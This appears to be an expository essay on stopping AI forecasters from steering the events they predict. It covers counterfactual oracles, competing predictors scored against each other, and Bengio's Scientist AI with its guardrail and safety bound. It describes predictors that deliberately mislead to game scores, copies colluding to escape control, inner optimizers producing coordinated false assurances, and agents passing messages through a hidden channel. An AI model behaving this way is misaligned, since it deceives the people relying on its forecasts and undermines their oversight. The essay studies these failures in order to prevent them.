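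This problem can arise even with a single oracle. If it forecasts a world in which it doesn't exist, it may predict that people there will build a replacement and ask it the same question. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a safe question probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI. They are generally pessimistic about asking the model to assume that nobody reads its output.

They also consider asking only about the past, which a forecast can't change. The questions could cover the period between the model's latest training data and its construction, or an alternative history in which nobody developed powerful AI. But the model may still know that it exists and assume that every history must lead to its creation.

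None of these questions removes the reward for steering if the system cares about later scores. In the earlier example of a predictor that starts a panic, exaggerating lowered its score by 0.1 nats that day and raised it by 0.5 the next. With a 1% erasure rate, the drop counts only when the draw erases today's answer, so it averages 0.001. The gain counts only when people read today's answer and the draw erases tomorrow's, so it averages about 0.005, which is still about five times the drop. The counterfactual oracle therefore needs a myopic objective as much as an ordinary predictor does.

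### Whether such forecasts are useful

The counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so the forecast can be wrong for the people who do read it. When the oracle publishes 30% for the bank with mild reactions, the true chance rises to 45%, and a depositor who trusts the figure will underestimate the danger. The error is largest where forecasts most affect the outcome. If depositors reacted only a fifth as strongly, the same report would be off by 3 points instead of 15.

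For warnings, though, it is often right to ask what would happen if nobody read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to prove false because somebody acted on them. A health ministry deciding whether to respond to an outbreak needs to know how many people will fall ill if it does nothing, and that answer is useful even though publishing it makes it wrong.

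Rubi and Johannes suggest making the imagined world more like the real one by replacing the oracle there with a simpler one whose answers are already fixed. If the simple oracle always reports 50%, the real oracle predicts what happens when depositors read 50%, and its forecast is 55%. Publishing 55% makes the true chance 57.5%, so the error falls to 2.5 points. The predictor doesn't search for a fixed point. However, someone has to choose the simple oracle, and a poor choice could lead to a forecast of 99% at the run-prone bank.

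In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose asking the predictor, for several values of q, what an event's probability would be if its answer were q. For the bank with mild reactions, accurate answers would follow the line 0.3 + 0.5q, and a user could see that 60% is the only report that stays correct once published. For the run-prone bank, a supervisor could see that publishing 5% leaves depositors calm and publishing 70% ruins the bank. A person who can take the bank's survival into account would then decide what to publish.

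Only one figure gets published, so developers can't check what the others would have caused. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately remains an open problem. When several reports would be correct, they suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the one that commits least about the future. Such a rule doesn't reward steering, but it can still lead to a bad result. If it means picking the figure closest to even odds, it would choose 48.5% for the run-prone bank, although 5% would also be correct and far better for depositors.

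Bengio and colleagues draw on earlier ideas for isolating an oracle from its effects, but they apply this to training by requiring that no training signal depend on the effects of deployed predictions.

### Asking about each option

A forecast usually affects an event because somebody reads it and decides what to do. A conditional forecast gives the probability of the event for each decision that person might make. If a bank supervisor asks how likely a bank is to survive if it gets an emergency loan, and if it merges, the forecast can't change either probability by changing the decision, because each answer already assumes a particular decision. A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is the special case in which the decision is to ignore the forecast.

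But the supervisor will take only one option, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to the bank. Suppose the bank has a 50% chance of surviving with the loan and a 25% chance with the merger. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the supervisor chooses the loan, and the forecaster's expected log loss is 0.69. If it instead reports that the loan gives only a 20% chance, the supervisor chooses the merger. Its honest forecast for the merger then has an expected loss of 0.56, because the outcome is easier to predict, and its false forecast for the loan is never tested.

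Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule removes the reward for steering for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats every outcome the same way, so developers can use it without first rating how good or bad each outcome would be. Other researchers showed that the decision maker can get honest forecasts by giving every option some chance of selection. But this means occasionally taking terrible options on purpose, such as letting a sound bank fail, which few bank supervisors would do to check a forecast.

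Hudson gives a medical example in which the incentive leads to avoidable deaths. A type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the hospital gives extra care only to patients whose forecast risk is above 70%, a predictor making a single forecast scores best by saying exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the care. Asking one predictor for conditional forecasts doesn't help, because it can report a 90% risk without extra care and a false 95% risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the predictor's expected Brier loss is 0.09. Honest forecasts would save most of the patients but give an expected loss of 0.16.

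### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each one by how far it beats the others:

score = average loss of the other predictors − own loss.

The two predictors' scores always add up to zero. If both report honestly, each scores zero whether the hospital gives the extra care or withholds it. An easier question lowers both losses equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the hospital towards it. For the same reason, neither gains by making the world less predictable.

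The hospital also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, it uses the more favourable forecast for each option. Suppose both predictors report a 95% risk with extra care, so the hospital withholds it. If one switches to the honest figure of 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the honest predictor outscores the other by 0.56. If a predictor instead makes a bad option look good, the hospital chooses that option and an honest rival outscores that predictor. In both cases, when a false report changes the decision, a rival can score higher by reporting honestly.

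Hudson proves that when all the predictors know the true probabilities, in every Nash equilibrium the decision maker chooses the same option they would choose with full information. The forecasts for that option are honest. Predictors also lose nothing by being honest about the other options, but small errors in those forecasts may go uncorrected. Large errors are less stable, because a rival predictor could make the neglected option look attractive and outscore the others once the decision maker chose it.

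A further theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule that can give this guarantee must score each predictor by its margin over the average of the others, apart from a term that depends only on the others' reports. Hudson infers that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

In practice, decision makers may be reluctant to believe only the most favourable forecast, since doing so discards half of the advice. With two predictors, the hospital can average their forecasts instead if its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the rest. Hudson's 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging works again if groups of predictors can change their reports together, or if the decision maker occasionally leaves a randomly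 chosen predictor out of the average.

If the decision maker chooses partly at random, competition can also produce honest forecasts for options that are rarely chosen. Under mild conditions on how the decision maker randomizes, the predictors report honestly on every option that has some chance of being chosen, and the decision maker chooses each option with the same probability as under full information. The decision maker can give the worst options zero probability, so a hospital could choose at random between two promising treatments without ever withholding care to test a forecast.

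Broad options leave room for steering. If "emergency loan" covers loans of any size, a predictor could still influence the size. Splitting it into many detailed options prevents this, and Hudson shows that the decision maker doesn't need to compare them all. Repeatedly dividing the options in half finds the best of 1,000 in about ten comparisons. With an additional forecast of which option the decision maker will choose, only one comparison is needed, between that option and all the rest.

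Hudson tested the scheme in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences chose actions more often when they looked better, and the training gradient ran through that choice, so ordinary training directly rewarded steering.

Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions chosen but lost accuracy across all eight actions, and the decision maker's results soon stopped improving. Competing models became more accurate on both measures, and the decision maker's results kept improving. In a second test, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed more of the steering, and did so faster, than training that blocked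 the gradient through the choice. These results are good evidence that the incentive works as the theory predicts, but the simulation is tiny and its predictors did no planning.

### Copies, collusion and unequal knowledge

Because the scores add up to zero, two predictors that aim only to maximize their own scores can't both gain by colluding. They could both gain if they shared another goal, such as misleading the hospital or escaping its control. Both could then report that extra care is useless and accept a score of zero, the same score they would have received for honest reports.

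Copies of one model know the same things, as the theorem requires. But the proof also assumes that each predictor can change its report while the others stay fixed, and copies that expect to reason alike may not share that assumption. If two copies will always give the same report, both will score zero whatever they say, so the score gives them no reason to be honest or dishonest. Their answers would then depend on whatever else they learned in training.

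The incentive to steer returns when one predictor knows more than the other. Suppose one predictor knows the patient's true risks, its rival knows nothing and always reports 50%, and the hospital averages their forecasts. The rival's expected Brier loss is 0.25 whatever the hospital does. If the informed predictor is honest, the hospital gives the extra care, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.09 lower than its rival's. If it instead reports a risk of 95% with the care and 90% without, the averages are 72.5% and 70%, so the hospital withholds the care and the predictor's advantage grows to 0.16. Training two versions of one model together should keep their knowledge similar, but Hudson leaves the case of unequal knowledge for future work.

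The table compares the methods by the routes of influence they close.

| Method | Route it closes | Routes it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Readers' reactions to the answer being scored | Later questions, repeated questions, other predictors | Few scores, and forecasts for a world without readers |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Long persuasive messages | Harmful or self-fulfilling answers on the list, messages spread over several answers | Very short answers |
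| Question about an unread world | Readers' reactions in the imagined world | Other predictors, later questions | Strange inferences from unlikely conditions |
| Conditional forecasts from one predictor | Changing an outcome by changing the decision, once the question fixes that decision | The choice between options, details the options omit | No score for options not taken |
| Zero-sum competition | The choice between options | Omitted details, collusion for a shared goal, unequal knowledge | Two or more predictors with the same knowledge |

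## Training that never sees the consequences of its predictions

A developer can also choose not to score a predictor on anything that happens after its release. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a 2026 version of the Scientist AI that works this way, and they make the most developed argument so far that a very capable predictor can stay free of goals. Bengio, a computer scientist, leads the work and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build the system.

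LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to forecast the results. Because he controls part of what he is forecasting, he can make his forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. This helps him only if the forecast is judged by the match he goes on to play, so he gains nothing from it if the judges test him on past tournaments instead. He might still want Brazil to lose for another reason, such as a bet. The designers of an AI predictor therefore also need reason to think that training won't make it prefer particular outcomes in this way.

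### Separating facts from claims

People write for a purpose, and a model that learns to continue their text may learn to imitate the purpose too. Bengio and colleagues would therefore convert the data before training on it, a step they call contextualization. Each item would become either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a communication act, which records that a source said something at a certain time. A bank's claim that its loans are sound would become "the bank stated in March that its loans are sound", which is true even if the loans are bad.

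The predictor then has to treat the claim itself as an unobserved fact that may help explain the record. Suppose 90% of banks have sound loans, all of those banks say so, and 60% of the others say so too. A text predictor should give a 96% chance that a bank will say its loans are sound. The Scientist AI's predictor, asked whether the loans are sound, should answer 90% before the bank speaks and about 94% after the bank says they are.

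This partly answers an objection in *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, that any model trained on human text can end up playing a malicious character. A predictor trained on contextualized data learns that somebody wrote a threat, but never has to write one. It could still learn the wrong meaning of "true", such as "what a respected source would say". Where the data include measurements, they would expose the difference. For things nobody can measure directly, such as a banker's intentions, the designers assume that one consistent meaning of "true" fits the whole dataset better than any substitute. Bengio and colleagues say this assumption still needs testing. They also specify what contextualization must achieve, but don't give an algorithm for it.

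### A target that doesn't move

The predictor is trained to match a posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by updating a prior, or starting set of beliefs, on the data. The prior covers a vast range of theories about how the world works and favours short ones. Each theory gains or loses weight according to how well it fits the data. If two theories end up with half the weight each, and one gives a bank a 2% chance of failing while the other gives it 20%, the posterior probability of failure is 11%.

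The designers fix the prior and the dataset before training starts, so nothing the network does can change its training target, the posterior. The loss is zero only when every answer matches the posterior. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor or the prior leaves out the truth, but these errors don't serve a goal.

Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant when the loss, the updates, and the choice among saved versions of the network do not depend on what the model's deployed predictions bring about. This rules out releasing two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts come true. That ban matters because this kind of selection led even myopic learners to change their own data in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalize it for misjudging the effects a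 forecast would have, but not for causing those effects.

There is also a formal definition. Let σ be a way of swapping possible futures for one another that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. Write Q(y | x) for the probability that the predictor gives to y when told x. The predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

Suppose a fair coin will decide tomorrow which of two banks gets an inspection. Swapping heads and tails, along with everything that follows from each, is permitted, so the predictor must give both outcomes the same probability. If it gave heads 60%, it would be treating one future as more likely without any support from the past or the prior.

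The posterior passes this test because it is calculated from the prior and the dataset, which lies in the past, and a swap changes neither. A predictor that answers 50% to every question also passes, so passing doesn't imply accuracy. Bengio and colleagues require training to be as likely to turn the mirror image of a network into the mirror image of a result as to turn the original network into that result. They don't require every half-trained network to pass, since such networks will have lopsided errors by chance.

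### The random walk

The example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step shows what the formal rule does. If the predictor publishes any probability between 25% and 75% that the number will move up, that probability comes true. A predictor judged only on accuracy can therefore still steer the number towards 10.

Now reverse every future coin toss, and replace each published probability with its opposite, so that 75% becomes 25%. Every path upwards becomes a path downwards. If the prior treats all possible sets of published probabilities as equally likely, this is a permitted swap, and a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

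Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z),

where z is the current number. Its reports at 5 and −5 must add up to 100%, and its report at 0 must be 50%.

| Current number | Report when steering towards 10 | Report when steering towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |

The rule forbids steering towards 10 but allows steering towards 0, even though a predictor can hold the number just as close to 0 as to 10. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The rule also allows a predictor to pull towards 10 from positive numbers if it pulls equally hard towards −10 from negative ones. If the predictor reports 75% for the favoured direction, a number starting at 1 would reach 10 before −10 about 83% of the time.

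More symmetry gives more protection. In a variant, the numbers are arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock, and a random shift after release makes every position equally likely. The predictor must then give the same report at every position, so it can't make the number settle at any of them.

Real events have fewer obvious symmetries. A bank's failure and its survival, for example, have different probabilities and different aftermaths. Unless the prior treats them as interchangeable, no permitted swap exchanges them, so the formal rule doesn't exclude a preference for failure. The plain ban on training signals from consequences still applies, but Bengio and colleagues leave to later work how closely the ban and the formal property correspond. They also say the property is hard to check by observing a system's answers.

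### Publishing as an intervention

If the predictor learned that a competent rival had published a 99% chance that some bank would fail, it should infer that the bank's accounts look bad, but it shouldn't infer this from its own published figure. Bengio and colleagues would train it to treat its publications as interventions, as if somebody had set the figure from outside. It would then expect publishing 99% to change what depositors do, but wouldn't treat the figure as evidence about the bank's past.

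The predictor can then estimate the chance of failure for each possible published figure q. Code outside the predictor, called the scaffold, uses these estimates to look for a fixed point:

q = Q(the bank fails | publish q).

Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing among fixed points by a rule that ignores consequences. The later paper instead lets the scaffold choose the figure with the least predicted harm, provided that the rule is explicit and people audit it. For the run-prone bank, the scaffold would then publish 5%. When there is no fixed point, it can publish the figure with the smallest mismatch. In the Covid-19 example, even that figure would be far off, so publishing nothing might be better.

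The scaffold also runs the guardrail before releasing any answer, and the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so it withholds the figure.

The guardrail measures the increase in a harm's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the harm's probability. Suppose the designers list a bank's failure as a harm, its chance of failing is 5% if no figure is published, and the limit is an increase of 0.5. The guardrail would then allow a published figure to raise the chance to just under 8%. Publishing 99% for the run-prone bank would raise the log-odds by about 7.5, far over the limit.

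But withholding a figure can cause harm. If depositors notice that the page goes blank only for banks whose figures could start a run, a blank page could start one too. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it carries its own risks need a separate analysis.

### Whether agency has gone or only moved

A scaffold that publishes 5% because doing so keeps the bank open is choosing an output for its effects. Together, the scaffold and the predictor are an agent in the sense used here, though with a modest aim. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, acknowledge this and place agency in the external scaffold, which receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the predictor estimates the benefits and harms.

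Moving agency out of the network and into readable code is an improvement when the code is short. An auditor can confirm that the scaffold picks the figure with the least predicted harm, and can change the rule if it is bad. But the auditor can't tell from the code whether the harm estimates are right, because the network still produces them. The design also allows a scaffold to consult an untrusted agentic model and use the predictor to check that model's proposals. Much of the planning then happens inside a neural network again, and safety depends on how well the checks work.

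A short program can turn a predictor into an agent by picking the action the predictor rates highest. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio described doing this deliberately by asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes a modified form of training can give such an agent similar guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as current research.

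*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical essay on the earlier proposals, points out that no theorem about training can ensure that nobody adds a scaffold, so keeping the predictor away from dangerous scaffolds is a matter of governance. The 2026 paper doesn't claim otherwise, and its safety argument also leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes.

### The safety bound

Real training does not reach the posterior, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely the resulting imperfect predictor is to be dangerous. The designers choose a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit on acceptable risk. A predictor counts as dangerous if, over the whole deployment, its answers would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than the limit after passing through the guardrail, compared with never answering.

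Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same loss. The theorem is that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell,

where

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks' parameters are random, before training;
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

In each band, the share of dangerous predictors before training is at most R_shell, and the share after training is at most C_bad times the share before. Averaging over the bands proves the bound. It is harder to show that C_bad and R_shell are small.

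The bound is the product of the two factors. In a made-up example, if one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Nobody has measured either factor for a real system.

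The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm would require it to wrongly approve 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the share is this small almost entirely because the example does. If one false belief, such as that the users are more resilient than they are, produced all 10,000 mistakes, the share would be 1%.

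Bengio (2025) argued in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. That alone doesn't show that training will avoid them, since accurate predictors also fill a tiny part of the space and training finds them anyway. The bound deals with this by comparing only predictors with similar losses. But this means researchers can't estimate the share of agentic predictors at low losses by generating networks and counting, because R_shell covers randomly generated networks that happen to predict well, and a random network almost never does.

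The argument for a small C_bad is that training has no direct signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, through something else it responds to. This is a reason to expect less selection for effects than in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't quantify how likely such an accident is.

| Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proof |
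| The bound follows from its two factors | Proof |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Geometric argument, with a proof for an idealized case |
| Training doesn't concentrate on them | Argument from the missing signal |
| The posterior's own answers, behind the guardrail, are safe | Assumption |
| The predictor learns the intended meaning of "true" | Argument, with proposed tests |

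The idealized case treats a band as a sphere in a very high-dimensional space, where predictors with the necessary combination of errors become exponentially rare. Bengio and colleagues note that these predictors could no longer be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

The assumption about the posterior's own answers is needed because small risks add up. Suppose each release adds 0.4 to the log-odds of harm, which is under the limit of 0.5, and the effects accumulate. Ten releases would raise a 5% chance to 74%. A guardrail that checks each answer separately would approve all ten, so a real deployment would also need a limit on the total increase.

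Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result that doesn't use C_bad, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor eventually will be too. This result doesn't protect against a dangerous predictor that appears before training gets that far.

### An inner optimizer with a low loss

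Forecasting people well may require something like a general planner inside the network, and that planner might acquire an aim of its own. Dangerous predictors would then be more common among good predictors than among bad ones. R_shell is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any band, so it would be large even if they were very rare overall. C_bad would also grow if training reached networks with planners more readily than other networks with the same loss.

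The 2026 paper replies that serious harm requires a coordinated pattern of false assurances, and that such patterns are rare whether the errors come from an inner optimizer or from ordinary inaccuracy. But an inner optimizer is a single compact mechanism that can produce many coordinated errors, so treating those errors as independent overstates how rare such patterns are.

The errors also might not be noticeable in the loss. The design guarantees questions about harm a share of the training, but the situations in which the network would lie might make up a tiny part of that share. As with very unlikely premises, even large errors in those situations would barely change the average loss.

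Bengio and colleagues also rely on explanations to expose a hidden aim. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved facts that bear on a question, the predictor gives each a probability, and the system can average its answer over these possibilities. For example, if a bank's auditor is 70% likely to be careful, and the bank is 4% likely to fail with a careful auditor and 20% likely to fail with a careless one, its overall chance of failure should be 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.8%. Training penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so a false conclusion would need a set of false steps consistent with it.

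*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models have this consistency without Scientist AI training. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly and, in separate calls, estimated other probabilities from which the first could be calculated. For the most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate and the calculated one differed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent, and remained so when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger inconsistencies tended to go with larger errors. When the two estimates were far apart, the direct one was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they nearly agreed.

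Consistency checks can therefore help find unreliable answers without anyone knowing the truth, but they are weaker against systematic deception. A predictor could pass by putting the bank's chance of failure at 1% with a careful auditor, 2% with a careless one and 1.3% overall, even if all three figures were badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs the network never puts into words could escape the check, and that an inner optimizer hidden in the parameters remains a concern.

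They suggest taking networks with similar losses and testing whether anything the training process responds to, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which networks behave dangerously on a stand-in task. A strong correlation would be evidence that C_bad is large.

### Agents among the hypotheses

The posterior averages over theories of the world, and some of those theories contain agents. Most such theories are harmless and necessary. Forecasting a bank run, for example, requires a theory of how depositors behave. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how some might cause harm, a problem now known as the malign prior. A prior that favours short theories gives some weight to short descriptions of universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that somebody elsewhere makes decisions using this prior. They could arrange for part of their universe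 to reproduce that person's data, which would give their universe a high posterior weight, and then introduce false predictions where these would most help their own plans.

The 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI replied that encoding goals makes a theory longer, which lowers its prior weight. Ten extra bits of agentic instructions cut that weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten. A theory with an agenda should also fit the data less well, because the agenda sometimes distorts its predictions.

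The first part of this reply is weaker than it sounds. A factor of 1,024 is about 6.9 nats, so over a million records a theory can make up the difference by fitting each record better by seven millionths of a nat. In Christiano's argument, the theory also doesn't have to specify the beings' goals, because simple physical laws produce the beings. The second part holds only if the beings distort predictions that the dataset can test. If they wait for questions outside the dataset, the theory loses no weight. The scenario is unlikely in practice mostly because it requires too much computation, since no trainable network could simulate a universe in enough detail to find out what its inhabitants would predict. A hypothesis about a strategic actor that required less computation might not face that obstacle.

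The 2026 paper adds that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without acting like one. If such an agent became a leading explanation of the data, people could discover it by asking for explanations, and the predicted harm would rise, so the guardrail would withhold more. This works for a fraudster who falsifies a bank's accounts, because a predictor that assigns the fraud a high probability will also predict that the bank will fail. It doesn't work for a hypothesis whose agent makes harm look unlikely, because the posterior would then underestimate the harm. The safety bound wouldn't reveal this error because it uses the posterior to determine which predictors are dangerous, so a predictor that copied a corrupted posterior perfectly could count as safe.

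The earlier paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) used a more cautious guardrail, which estimated an action's risk from whichever plausible theory predicted the most harm. If a plausible theory with 1% of the weight predicts a 90% chance of harm and the rest predict none, the weighted average is 0.9%, but the cautious estimate is 90%. As long as the true theory stays among the plausible ones, the estimate can't fall below the true risk, even if other theories predict less harm. However, a single plausible theory that overestimates harm can block a harmless action.

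That guarantee requires the prior to give the true theory some weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that confirming this for a system used across the open world would mean checking that its model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. The objection predates any dispute about C_bad and R_shell, but part of it also applies to the newer theorem. That theorem can hold when the true theory is missing from the prior, but it then limits danger as judged by a mistaken posterior.

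### From one training run to the next

A later training dataset may record what happened after the previous predictor's release. The sequence of training runs can then form a feedback loop, even if no single run uses signals from the consequences of its own predictions.

Suppose 100 banks have similar accounts and each has a 5% chance of failing. The first predictor wrongly publishes 99% for ten of them, which starts runs on those banks. About 14 banks fail instead of five. If the new dataset records the accounts and the failures but not the published figures, the successor will learn that banks with such accounts fail 14% of the time. If it also records the figures as interventions, the successor can learn that the accounts imply 5% and that the published figures caused the additional failures. The design depends on a complete record of published figures, including those that reached depositors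 through newspapers or other companies' products.

Without selection, this loop may only produce drift, which can settle down as it does in Hardt's model of retraining. But tests that look safe could introduce selection. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to compare candidates by their accuracy on the fixed dataset. Suppose the dataset contains those ten ruined banks. A candidate that resembles the first predictor and gives them a 99% chance of failure will score better than one that correctly infers a 5% chance from their accounts. Developers would then be favouring candidates that resemble a predictor that caused bank runs, even though they never looked at any candidate's consequences.

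Customers can also select among predictors. A bank supervisor who compares two companies' track records and renews the contract with the more accurate one is choosing based on what happened after deployment, and the training rules don't apply to that choice. To keep the whole sequence consequence-invariant, buyers would have to judge predictors only on events the predictors couldn't have influenced, which would exclude much of the record buyers most want to see.

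### Several predictors at once

The safety bound covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it holds when several interact. Guardrails that limit each company's influence can fail to limit their combined influence, just as they can fail to limit influence that accumulates over time. If five websites each publish a warning that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a bank's failure, each stays under a limit of 0.5, but together they could raise the chance of failure from 5% to 28%. A shared limit would require each company to know what the others were about to publish.

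Using one predictor to check another helps less if they are copies of each other. Copies trained on the same data will tend to understate the same harms, so the second approval may add little to the first.

Copies may also be less isolated than their designers think. Lu and Bengio describe how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, meant to work separately on security tests, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had left notes for one another in a service for installing software. They had tools and tasks to complete, so the incident is poor evidence about a predictor that outputs only probabilities, but it shows that developers can overlook a communication route between instances for months. Lu and Bengio treat the predictor as one of several protections, along with access limits, independent checks and monitoring.

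### What exists so far

The 2026 paper contains no experiments with a trained Scientist AI. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page featured two papers about the design and a study of whether existing language models notice disturbances to their internal activity, but no trained Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components at scale. According to Wiblin's summary of the April interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model on the scale of the leading companies' models would cost billions.

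Some of the premises can be tested without a model of that size. Researchers could train many small predictors on contextualized data, let a few of their forecasts influence a simulated market, and search among predictors with similar losses for ones that steer the market. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar search and note that it can only count against the theory. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none might just mean that the search was too weak.
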